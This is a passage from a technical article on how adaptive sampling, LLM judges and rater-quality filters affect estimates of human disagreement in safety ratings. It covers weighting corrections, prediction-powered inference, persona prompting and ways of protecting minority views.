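| A | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 140 | 34 | – | 140 |

The plain average is 34 flags in 140 ratings, or 24 per cent. Inverse probability weighting divides each rating by the probability of collecting it, which restores the total of 140 flags and the rate of 14 per cent. Let Yᵢ be 1 if rating i is a flag and 0 otherwise, let πᵢ be its selection probability, and let ξᵢ be 1 if the project collects it and 0 if not. The estimate for a pool of n ratings is

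(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢYᵢ/πᵢ.

Weighting each sampled rating by the inverse of its selection probability gives an estimate that is right on average. For example, a rating with a one-in-ten chance of selection is sampled a tenth of the time, and counts ten times when it is.

The formula fails if any selection probability is zero. If the rule excluded group B, there would be no group B ratings to scale up, and the estimate would settle at 9 per cent however many ratings group A supplied. A tiny probability is nearly as bad. If each of group B's ratings had a 1 per cent chance of selection, the project would collect none of them 37 per cent of the time. When it did collect some, each flag among them would add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

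The project also has to record each probability at the moment of selection, because an adaptive rule keeps changing it. Suppose group B's first 50 raters would flag 60 per cent of their prompts and its last 50 would flag 40 per cent, while the rule lowers the selection probability from 0.5 to 0.1 halfway through. The project will typically collect 15 flags in the first half and 2 in the second. Dividing each count by its recorded probability gives 30 and 20, for the correct total of 50. Dividing all 17 flags by the overall collection rate of 0.3 gives 57. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring option, like the plug-in greedy rule, produces only probabilities of 0 and 1, which don't allow this correction. Thompson sampling produces usable probabilities, although the researcher may have to simulate many draws to estimate them.

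In ordinary surveys, researchers must estimate how likely each person was to respond. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that a project that sets its own selection probabilities knows them exactly. However, these match the probabilities of getting ratings only if the selected raters answer. If half of the raters selected from group B decline, that group's true probabilities of providing ratings are half the recorded ones.

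### Stopping early understates dissent

Suppose 20 per cent of people would flag a prompt. The project collects two ratings, stops if neither is a flag, and otherwise collects two more.

| First two ratings | Chance | Total ratings | Average share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 64% | 2 | 0% |
| One flag | 32% | 4 | 35% |
| Two flags | 4% | 4 | 60% |

The project's average estimate is 13.6 per cent, about a third below the true share of 20 per cent. The average is too low because the estimate stays at zero when neither of the first two raters dissents, while two further ratings pull it back towards 20 per cent when the first two overstate the dissent.

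Measures of disagreement can be more biased. If the project stops whenever the first two raters agree, the usual estimate of the variance averages 0.089 instead of 0.16, even with the correction for small panels. Dividing total flags by total ratings avoids the bias only if every prompt has the same flag rate. If half of the prompts have a flag rate of zero and the others have a rate of 40 per cent, the true average is 20 per cent, but this calculation gives about 25 per cent because the contested prompts receive more ratings.

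Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under certain adaptive sampling rules, the plain average for every group is too low in expectation, unless the number of ratings from the group doesn't depend on what its members answered. The theorem applies if a higher average from a group never makes the rule less likely to sample that group again and if, when the rule passes over a group, that group's ratings don't affect which other group it picks.

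In the simplest case, the rule takes one rating from each of two groups and a third from whichever has the higher average, with ties going to group A. If the true flag rates are 10 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B, the estimates average 7.75 and 38.75 per cent. A developer using this rule to find the group that objects most would, on average, underestimate how often both groups object. Neyman allocation assigns ratings based on variance instead of the average, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. But when dissent is rare, more flags also mean more variance, so a variance-based rule can also leave estimates that are too low by chance uncorrected.

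### What the repairs cost

Weighting can correct the bias from the early-stopping rule if the project adds some randomness. Suppose that after two ratings without a flag, it continues with a probability of 25 per cent and gives the extra ratings a weight of four. The average estimate returns to 20 per cent, and the project uses 3.04 ratings per prompt instead of 2.72. The weighted estimate makes sense only as an average over many prompts, because a single prompt's estimated share is 200 per cent if both extra raters flag it.

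Nie and colleagues compared three ways to correct the bias in simulations with 8 to 40 observations. Data splitting takes two observations whenever the rule picks a group, uses one to guide later choices and keeps the other for the final estimate. It removes the bias, but its mean squared error was 1 to 35 per cent higher than the plain average's, because the estimate uses only half of the data. Inverse probability weighting, which they tested on only one of the rules, had 2.4 to 4 times the plain average's error.

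Their own method, conditional maximum likelihood, estimates the group averages that best explain the data, given the choices made under the rule. It removed 82 to 98 per cent of the bias and reduced the error by 1 to 60 per cent. It requires the analyst to know the rule exactly and the project to add random noise to the rule's scores before each choice. Data splitting also has to be planned from the start, so neither method can correct a dataset that somebody else has already collected adaptively.

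Setting quotas from a pilot creates a milder version of the problem if the pilot ratings also enter the final average. Liu and colleagues used such averages when they found that learned quotas beat proportional ones on most of the question-answering systems. The averages were biased by up to 1.83 percentage points, and nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 75 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the system. When the researchers combined the same labels in two unbiased ways, the learned quotas beat the proportional ones on a single system with one method and on none with the other. Much of the learned quotas' apparent advantage therefore depended on using biased averages.

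### Correcting a model's predictions

Model predictions can reduce the noise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines a model's predictions for every item with human labels for some of them. Suppose a language model predicts flags for 6 per cent of the 1,000 possible ratings. The project collects 100 of the ratings at random and finds 15 flags where the model predicted 7. The model's predictions are therefore about 8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 6 + 8 = 14 per cent. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model's accuracy, because it uses the human sample to estimate the model's error.

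Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extended the method to unequal selection probabilities. If fᵢ is the model's prediction of rating i, their estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ].

The first term is the average of the model's predictions. The second corrects it with the human–model differences, each weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, the formula reduces to ordinary inverse probability weighting. Useful predictions make the differences smaller, so the large weights multiply smaller numbers. Multiplying every prediction by a constant λ can reduce the influence of a poor model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased.

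The number of human ratings that model ratings can save depends on R², the share of the variance in individual human ratings that the model can predict. Kim shows that matching the precision of n human ratings takes at least n(1 − R²) human ratings, however many model ratings are added. With an R² of 0.7, matching 200 human ratings takes at least 60, and 65 are enough when combined with 2,000 model ratings.

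Disagreement among raters limits R². Suppose 10 per cent of people would flag each prompt in one half of the set, and 50 per cent would flag each prompt in the other half. A model that predicted these shares perfectly would have an R² of only 0.19, because it could not predict which individuals would flag a prompt. It could therefore save at most 19 per cent of the ratings. The savings are largest on questions where people mostly agree, which are the least interesting for a study of value disagreement.

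Projects can get more accurate estimates from the same model by keeping the probability it gives each category, rather than only the most likely category. *Beyond Hard Labels* compared the two approaches with three models. After direct correction with human labels, using probabilities reduced error by 3.4 to 20.8 per cent in regression estimates, such as how the rate of hate speech differs between platforms. Without human correction, probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons.

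### When uncertainty scores help

Zrnic and Candès call their method active inference because it collects human labels mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. For a fixed expected number of labels, the best selection probability for a single overall average is proportional to

√E[(Yᵢ − fᵢ)²],

the typical size of the model's error on that rating. If the model simply predicts each group's average, this is the group's standard deviation, and the rule becomes Neyman allocation. The typical error is unknown in advance, so the researcher substitutes an uncertainty score. In their best case, the method needed over 80 per cent fewer labels than random sampling without a model.

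Bad scores can make the method worse than uniform random sampling. Suppose the scores imply a typical error of 0.05 on half the ratings and 0.5 on the other half, and the budget covers a tenth of the pool. The table shows the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule, with uniform sampling set to 100 in each column.

| Sampling rule | Scores are right | True error is 0.4 everywhere |
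|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to the scores | 60 | 303 |
| Halfway between the two | 72 | 120 |

Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, and use an equal mixture by default when labels arrive one at a time. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the best mixture from the data and allow for errors in that estimate. On survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, they deliberately trained a model on few examples so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Active sampling then did worse than uniform sampling, while the adjusted mixture did better than both.

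In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) choose selection probabilities for the exact quantity being estimated, including differences between groups. Group A is nine times as large as group B, so if the model is equally accurate for both, their variance formula implies that measuring the gap requires equal numbers of ratings from each group. Each rating from B must therefore have nine times the selection probability of a rating from A. In a test comparing rates of heart enlargement in patients over and under 40, OPAL's labels were as informative as almost three times as many randomly chosen labels used without a model.

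Liu and colleagues used a tougher comparison, a plan that divided the items into ten strata by automatic score and sampled each in proportion to its size. This plan needs no pilot or uncertainty estimates. Across 19 question-answering systems, a version of the robust method beat uniform sampling within the same procedure on 18 but beat the stratified plan on only four, so much of the benefit of the scores was available without adaptive sampling.

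They also set quotas from the scores alone. This reduced the mean squared error on 13 of the 19 systems, with effects ranging from a 50 per cent reduction to a 72 per cent increase. In the worst case, the judge gave every answer in the top stratum a probability close to 1 of being supported by its source, although people accepted only 77 per cent of them. The rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. In a study of disagreement, an overconfident model can therefore make a contested group of items look settled.

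Unequal allocation may save little even with accurate information. In Kim's calculations with two types of item, it saved up to 12.9 per cent of human ratings when the model's R² was 0.8 on one type and 0.1 on the other, but barely 2 per cent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

### Perspective-Driven Inference

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* applies these ideas to rater groups with a method called Perspective-Driven Inference, which estimates a separate average for each group. The researchers tested it on 1,000 existing ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The method could reveal 200 ratings in each task.

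1. The model rates every text.
2. In the pilot, the procedure reveals 100 human ratings chosen uniformly at random.
3. A second model, the error predictor, learns to predict the squared difference between the human and model ratings. It uses only the rater's demographic traits, such as age, gender, race and education, and ignores the text.
4. The procedure makes each remaining rating's selection probability proportional to its predicted squared error, and mixes in 10 per cent uniform sampling so that no probability is zero.
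5. It reveals a batch of ratings, retrains the error predictor and repeats, for three batches in all.
6. It estimates each group's average separately.

For group g, the estimate has the form

θ̂_g = λ × (weighted mean of model ratings, unrevealed texts) + weighted mean of (human rating − λ × model rating), revealed texts.

The procedure weights revealed ratings by 1/π and the others by 1/(1 − π), and it tunes λ to the data. It computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

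The table compares the method with prediction-powered inference under uniform sampling, using GPT-5.2 as the model proxy. Errors are average absolute errors in percentage points, and coverage is the share of 20 trials in which the interval contained the true average.

| Task and age group | Ratings: uniform | Ratings: adaptive | Error: uniform | Error: adaptive | Coverage: uniform | Coverage: adaptive |
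|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 2.93 | 5.51 | 100% | 90% |
| Politeness, 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 2.49 | 4.58 | 100% | 95% |
| Politeness, 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 | 85% | 95% |
| Politeness, average | – | – | 6.35 | 7.10 | 95% | 93% |
| Offensiveness, 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.38 | 7.31 | 100% | 95% |
| Offensiveness, 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.57 | 5.57 | 95% | 95% |
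| Offensiveness, 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 | 90% | 95% |
| Offensiveness, average | – | – | 3.86 | 6.04 | 95% | 95% |

The method improved the estimates for the oldest group, where the model's errors were largest, but made them worse for both younger groups. The researchers present it as a way to improve estimates for badly modelled groups and do not claim that it beats uniform sampling overall. The improvement for the oldest group is about what the extra ratings alone would produce. Increasing the ratings from 9.2 to 12.2 should reduce the error by about 13 per cent, and it fell by 18 per cent. Increasing them from 21.6 to 25.8 should reduce it by 8 or 9 per cent, and it fell by 7 per cent. With 20 trials, the difference between 85 and 95 per cent coverage is two trials.

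The younger groups' larger errors are harder to explain, since these groups lost only about 2 per cent of their ratings. The error on offensiveness tripled for the youngest group, which would normally require losing eight-ninths of the sample. The unequal weights are probably responsible. The error predictor uses gender, race and education as well as age, so people of the same age can have very different selection probabilities, and a few heavily weighted ratings may dominate the average.

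A fixed quota would have helped the oldest group more. The politeness data contained roughly 46 ratings from people aged 50 and over. Revealing 40 of them would have more than halved the error for that group, but errors for the younger groups would have risen by about 9 per cent because their samples would have been smaller. This plan requires deciding in advance that the oldest group's average matters as much as the others', but it doesn't require an error predictor.

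On synthetic data, the adaptive method had an advantage when the budget covered at least a fifth of the collection, because it needs enough labels to learn where the model fails.

### Why model error is an imperfect guide

The average number of ratings from Black raters rose from 28.8 under uniform sampling to 34.3 for politeness, but fell from 9.0 to 6.8 for offensiveness. That fall would increase the standard error of the group's average offensiveness rating by about 15 per cent if nothing else changed. The offensiveness pilot contained only four or five ratings from Black raters on average, so it gave the error predictor little evidence that the model predicted their ratings accurately.

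Even a perfect error predictor would not measure disagreement. For a given text, the expected squared error for a group is the variance of its members' ratings plus the square of the gap between their average and the model's rating. These two parts can require different numbers of human ratings to measure. Suppose the model rates every text one point lower than everybody over 50 does. The squared error is 1 for every rating, but a single human rating is enough to find the correction. If people over 50 are evenly divided between ratings of 2 and 4 and the model predicts 3, the squared error is also 1, but measuring that division takes many ratings.

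Model error can also be the same for groups whose ratings differ greatly. If everyone in one group rates a text 2, everyone in another rates it 4 and the model predicts 3, the error is the same for both, so the rule favours neither group. The spread of the human–model differences within each group would be a better guide to the number of ratings needed. A constant offset does not affect this spread, but the spread is hard to estimate from a small pilot, for the same reasons that make Neyman allocation unreliable there.

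Using squared error causes a further mismatch. Zrnic and Candès's formula for an overall average uses the square root of the expected squared error. Perspective-Driven Inference omits the square root, so a group with twice the typical error gets four times the selection probability instead of twice. If the aim is to estimate every group equally well, the probability should also be higher for small groups, but the rule doesn't include group size.

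The researchers checked three more datasets, using one open-weight model. For irony and for hate speech about Brexit, the model's error rates did not differ significantly between rater groups, so an adaptive rule would have been responding only to noise. The differences were largest in the third dataset, on sarcasm, where the model disagreed with 38 per cent of the ratings from Black evaluators and with 23 to 30 per cent of those from other ethnic groups. The method collected 38 per cent more ratings from Black evaluators and reduced the error for that group from 8.67 to 8.21 points, but the average error across ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51.

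They recommend using the pilot to check whether model error varies between groups before choosing an adaptive rule. A pilot of 100 ratings may be too small to show this. In the sarcasm data, it would include about 11 ratings from Black evaluators, so the model's measured error rate for that group would have a standard error of 14 points, as large as the differences the pilot was meant to detect.

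### Asking a model to play a group

Persona prompting is meant to replace human ratings by telling a model to answer as a person with particular traits, such as a 60-year-old woman with a college degree. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* compared this with a plain prompt and a prompt containing a few human-rated examples. The table gives the average error for offensiveness, in percentage points, without human correction. The models were current in early 2026 or older.

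| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Rated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |

Adding a persona reduced the error for only two of the eight models, by at most 2 points, and increased it by nearly 20 points for another. Adding a few examples of real ratings helped seven of the eight. On politeness, personas did better than the plain prompt for four models. No combination of model and prompt reached the target coverage on either task, and the highest coverage was 73 per cent. The confidence intervals are narrow because the model rates every text, but they are centred on the wrong value.

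Amin and colleagues cite research in which language models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they imitated its members. A project that uses a model as a proxy for raters may therefore get better estimates by asking it what share of people over 50 would find a comment offensive than by asking it to answer as one of them. The project still needs human ratings from that group to correct the model's estimate.

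### How many people a panel of models replaces

A project could instead query many models and use the spread of their answers as an estimate of human disagreement. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this on three tasks about how sentences relate to each other, with many human labels for each item, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They gave the items to 32 models and measured the squared distance between the models' label shares and the human shares. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average.

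If human opinion divides 60, 30 and 10 per cent between three labels, the expected squared distance between the label shares among m random people and the true shares is 0.54/m, or 0.18 for three people. By this measure, the panel of 32 models was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. Most of its error came from mistakes that the models shared, which averaging cannot remove. Extrapolating from the observed errors, the researchers estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would be only as accurate as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

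The panel looked more useful when judged by the variety of its errors, which were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. But varied errors are not the same as human disagreement. In one constructed panel of four judges, changing the answers to make the errors 14 per cent more varied also increased the squared distance from human opinion by 25 per cent. Choosing models for varied answers can therefore produce a convincing spread of opinion that matches the human one less well. The tests used ordinary prompts, not personas, and mostly concerned language inference. In a separate check on comments labelled for toxicity, another panel's errors were only as varied as those of about 2.8 people.

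## How adaptive allocation can hide minority views

Inverse probability weighting and corrected model predictions both depend on ratings the project has collected. If an adaptive rule stops asking the people who disagree, no later correction can recover their views. A project can lose these views during the pilot, or when it chooses an estimand, runs quality checks, uses a model to fill in missing answers, or divides raters into the wrong groups.

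### When the pilot finds no dissent

Suppose 10 per cent of a group would call a prompt harmful. If n random members rate it, the chance that nobody flags it is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 81 per cent with two ratings and 35 per cent with ten. It takes 29 ratings to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one flag. If the share of dissenters is p, the number of ratings needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

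| Share who dissent | Chance that 2 ratings miss it | Chance that 10 ratings miss it | Ratings for a 95% chance of one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 299 |

If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a tenth of its members dissent, and nobody else does, then 1% of the population dissents. A pilot that draws raters from the whole population then needs 299 of them, as in the last row. Recruiting from within the group cuts that number to 29.

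A single flag may be a mistake, and a project that requires at least two needs 46 ratings. Covering more groups takes even more ratings. If a tenth of the people in each of DIVE's 30 intersections dissent, a pilot with 29 ratings from each will miss the dissent in at least one of them 76 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding it in all 30 takes 61 ratings from each, or 1,830 for a single prompt.

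Few projects can run such a pilot, so the allocation rule has to keep sampling groups that look unanimous. The plug-in versions of Neyman allocation do not do this, and in one benchmark their error reached 79 times the ideal.

### Floors and a uniform reserve

The simplest floor is a minimum number of ratings. Guaranteeing 29 ratings from every intersection on each of DIVE's 1,000 images would take 870,000 ratings. Sorting the images into ten types and guaranteeing 29 ratings from every intersection on each type would take only 8,700, but this reliably reveals only dissent that is common across a whole type. If a tenth of a group objects to one image in twenty within a type and nobody in the group objects to the rest, only about one rating in 200 is a flag, and 29 ratings will usually contain none.

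A floor can also be a minimum probability of selection. Morikawa and colleagues built one into the clipped-gradient rule that they compared with TS-Neyman. With H groups, they replace the probability q that the rule would otherwise give a group with (1 − Hε)q + ε, so every group has a probability of at least ε of supplying the next rating. They let ε shrink during the study, but slowly enough that no group's ratings would ever stop for good. In a short study this guarantee can be weak. With two groups and 200 ratings, a floor of 1/t for the t-th rating, capped at a quarter, guarantees each group only about five ratings on average, while a floor of 1/√t with the same cap guarantees about 24.

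Another option is to reserve part of the budget for uniform sampling, which gives every possible rating the same probability u. With a 20 per cent reserve, a rating that the adaptive rule would select with probability π is instead selected with probability 0.8π + 0.2u. In the variance formula that Li and colleagues use, the part that depends on the sampling rule is the average of e²/π, where e² is the expected squared error of the model's prediction. Because the new probability is at least 0.8π, the reserve multiplies this part of the variance by at most 1/0.8, an increase of no more than 25 per cent.

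The probability is also never less than 0.2u, so no adaptive rule can make the sampling variance more than five times that of uniform sampling. The reserve often adds little variance when the adaptive rule works well. In the earlier example with uncertainty scores, uniform sampling had a variance of 100. Sampling in proportion to the scores gave 60 if the scores were right and 303 if they were wrong. With a 20 per cent reserve, the variances are 63 and 175.

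A larger reserve may be better still. In a simulation by Ma and Candès, a rule based on model uncertainty typically worked best when uniform sampling had 75 per cent of the weight in the mixture. Their own method, OPAL, did not consistently need a reserve.

A uniform reserve does little for small groups, because it samples them in proportion to their share of the pool. In a reserve of 200 ratings, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the pool supplies ten. If 10 per cent of the group dissents, those ten ratings will include no dissent about a third of the time. In the offensiveness task of *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, the 10 per cent of uniform sampling after the pilot supplied, on average, less than half a rating from Black raters, so it could hardly have prevented the fall in their numbers. Dividing the reserve equally among the groups would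 protect small ones better, and the 25 per cent limit would still hold.

### When only the average counts

Floors protect groups from noisy early estimates. But even with every group's exact variance, a rule designed only to estimate the population average would give a small group few, if any, ratings. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the population and flags prompts 40 percentage points more often than everyone else. Leaving it out entirely would shift the average by 0.8 points. With 200 ratings, the average has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the omission would be hard to detect from the average alone.

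The remedy is to include the groups in the objective. The search for representative statements on Polis similarly protects cohesive minorities by scoring how well each selection represents people. In the 200-rating example, Neyman allocation takes 31 ratings from group B, and the gap between the groups has a standard error of 9.3 points. A developer could require the standard error of group B's flag rate to be at most 7 points, which requires 51 ratings from that group. The standard error of the gap then falls to 7.4 points, while the variance of the estimated population rate rises by only 5 per cent. If every group matters equally, the methods of Aznag and colleagues can target the group with the least precise estimate.

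Such targets are still limited by the total number of ratings. Even an equal split of 200 ratings among 30 intersections gives each fewer than seven. A target based on the worst-estimated group also responds to spread in the ratings whatever its cause. If careless clicking raised a group's flag rate from 5 to 25 per cent, its variance would almost quadruple, and a rule designed for equal precision would collect almost four times as many ratings from that group.

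### When quality checks remove dissenters

To remove careless raters, many projects look for those who often disagree with others. Suppose everyone agrees about 80 per cent of the prompts and considers nine-tenths of these acceptable. On the other 20 per cent, one careful rater in ten answers "harmful" and the rest answer "acceptable". A member of this minority will agree with a random other rater about 82 per cent of the time. Someone who clicks "acceptable" on every prompt without reading it will agree about 90 per cent of the time, so a filter based on agreement will remove the careful dissenter first.

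In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that still contained the raters whom the original teams had classed as spammers. These raters made up 19 of the 123 in DICES-350 and 40 of the 207 in a survey of crowdworkers about their jobs. The first filter uses the average agreement between pairs of raters. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each rater gives that label rather than following a personal spamming habit.

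On the survey, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, MACE and pairwise agreement did better than keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters. Removing more than about 5 per cent generally moved the average ratings further from the genuine raters' average. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent, but on DICES-350 that means at most six people, leaving at least 13 of the 19 spammers.

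Most spammers' answers looked like those of genuine raters. The ones that stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, whereas many filters look for random answers. This may be partly because one way the DICES team identified spammers was by checking whether they gave every conversation the same label. But simulations by Fleisig and colleagues point to the same weakness. All three filters handled random clicking reasonably well, but the two based on agreement missed raters who always gave the most common answer. The researchers suggest also using information that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers.

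A bad filter can do more damage in an adaptive design. If the allocation rule gives more work to raters with high quality scores, dissenters receive fewer items, and each remaining dissenter has fewer like-minded raters to agree with, so their scores fall further. Dual active learning and AdaCrowd treat dissent as unreliability, so they are vulnerable to this problem.

### Separating spam from group disagreement

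*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE so that each rater group has its own true label for each item. The model jointly estimates these labels and each rater's competence, which is the probability that the rater gives the group's label instead of spamming. Disagreeing with the majority therefore lowers a rater's estimated competence only if the rest of the rater's group agrees with the majority.

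The main simulation divided 150 raters into a majority of 80 per cent and a minority of 20 per cent. Each of the 500 items had two possible answers and received five labels. The researchers varied the proportion of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the proportion of spam from none to a quarter. As disagreement increased, MACE, majority voting and three other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 per cent as spam rose to a quarter. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

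Small groups needed many more labels per item. With 10 per cent spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG reached 92 per cent accuracy with five labels per item for a group that made up 30 per cent of raters. It would have needed more than 15 to do the same for a group that made up 10 per cent. Random assignment explains most of this difference. Five random raters have a 17 per cent chance of including nobody from the 30 per cent group, and it takes 17 raters to bring the chance that low for the 10 per cent group. Assigning at least one or two raters from the small group to each item would fix this far more cheaply than tripling the number of labels.

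The simulation suits NUTMEG in two ways. All members of a group share the same opinion unless they are spamming, as the model assumes. The simulated spammers also answer at random, while the recognisable spammers that Fleisig and colleagues studied mostly repeated themselves. NUTMEG can in principle learn a rater's fixed habit, but the simulation did not test this. With real raters, NUTMEG would treat a rater who consistently disagrees with their group much as MACE treats one who consistently disagrees with the population.

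Ivey and colleagues also used NUTMEG to clean real ratings before training a classifier. For politeness, this classifier predicted each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. The researchers excluded groups that supplied 5 per cent or less of the ratings, so the test does not show how well the method works for the smallest groups.

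### When a model fills in missing answers

If an item has no raters from some group, NUTMEG can estimate that group's label from other items that the remaining groups labelled the same way. In a two-group study where the minority usually agrees with the majority, the estimate will be the majority's label, even on items where the minority disagrees. Adaptive group elicitation relies much more heavily on filled-in answers. Suppose it groups ten similar people, nine of whom support a policy, and asks only the one at the centre. If that person is a supporter, the model may well fill in support for all ten, and the next round will start with all ten recorded as supporters.

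Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, measured how accurately algorithms fill in the answers of unusual raters. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and compared the predictions with real ratings they had held back. They scored each rater by the average share of other people who gave a different answer to the same text. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the squared prediction error was 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 means a prediction was wrong by the full rating range. For yes-or-no predictions, this would mean 2.5 more mistakes in every 100 answers.

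Careless raters probably account for part of this effect, because they disagree with others and are hard to predict. The study did not find that algorithms did significantly worse for raters who had supplied fewer ratings. This result is only a correlation, but it suggests that collecting a few more ratings from a dissenter may not be enough for a model to predict that person well.

A project can check filled-in answers by collecting some ratings at random and keeping them out of both the model and the adaptive rule. If the model fills in "acceptable" for a whole group when 10 per cent would flag the prompt, 29 random ratings of that prompt from the group have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one flag. The check has to report errors separately for dissenters, because the filled-in answers in this example are 90 per cent accurate overall but wrong for every dissenter.

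The random ratings can also correct the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. But with 29 ratings, a corrected share of 10 per cent has a standard error of 5.6 points, so for one group on one prompt, it is much easier to check the estimate than to measure the share precisely. The project also needs fresh random ratings whenever it retrains the model on the old ones, because a model usually does well on answers it was trained on.

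### When the groups are wrong

Group targets and NUTMEG both depend on the project choosing the right groups. Suppose 40 per cent of young women and 40 per cent of older men would flag a prompt, but only 10 per cent of young men and 10 per cent of older women. If the four groups are the same size, women, men, younger people and older people all have a flag rate of 25 per cent. A rule that compares ages and genders separately will find no difference. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* acknowledges this limit of its method, which estimates averages for one trait at a time. Comparing combinations of age and gender reveals the pattern, but each combination has only a fraction of the raters.

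A trait may also matter only for certain content. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that included rater traits, features of the text and combinations of these. In one dataset about offensiveness and another about hate speech, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. A project that compared average ratings by age in its pilot could easily conclude that age didn't matter and stop balancing raters by age.

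Maurer and colleagues' model shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and the offensiveness data had only 262 raters, so a missing effect is only weak evidence that a trait is irrelevant. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets, so a project can't safely take its list of groups from another study.

### Finding groups from the answers

Grouping raters by their answers can capture dissent that no recorded trait predicts. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) trains a model to predict each rater's labels without demographic information, then clusters the model's internal representations of how people rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree with one another, and the researcher sets the number of clusters in advance.

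The number of clusters is partly a matter of judgment. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered people who had judged whether texts were sexist. It compared different numbers of clusters by silhouette score, which is high when raters resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other one. For English, three clusters scored highest, and their members answered "yes" 22, 44 and 64 per cent of the time. For Spanish, two clusters scored highest, at 0.465 compared with 0.355 for three. The paper used three anyway, because one of the two clusters contained people whose "yes" rates ranged from 7 to 89 per cent. Each of the three Spanish clusters held at least 17 per cent of the raters, so a distinct minority of 5 per cent would have been hidden inside a larger cluster.

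Sparse data make the clusters less reliable. If DIVE had assigned its images at random, two raters who each saw 50 of the 1,000 would have had 2.5 in common on average, and about 7 per cent of pairs would have had none. Two raters who agree on 90 per cent of images will agree on both of two shared images 81 per cent of the time, while two who agree on 70 per cent will do so 49 per cent of the time. Two shared images are therefore weak evidence of whether raters belong in the same cluster. Opinion groups on Polis are less reliable for the same reason when most votes are missing.

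Giving every rater the same 30 items would help. It would measure a 90 per cent agreement rate to within about 5.5 points, but would use more than half of a DIVE rater's 50 judgments. The researcher could then cluster the raters twice, using a different half of the shared items each time, and check whether the same people group together. The shared items also need to cover the subjects that might divide people, because 30 prompts about medical advice would not reveal raters' views on religion.

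### Who does the extra work

Most safeguards against losing minority views require more work from the people who hold them. Suppose the 200-rating study recruits 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. The plan that best measures the gap takes 75 ratings from A and 125 from B. That averages less than one rating per person in group A and 12.5 per person in group B, or 15 times as many.

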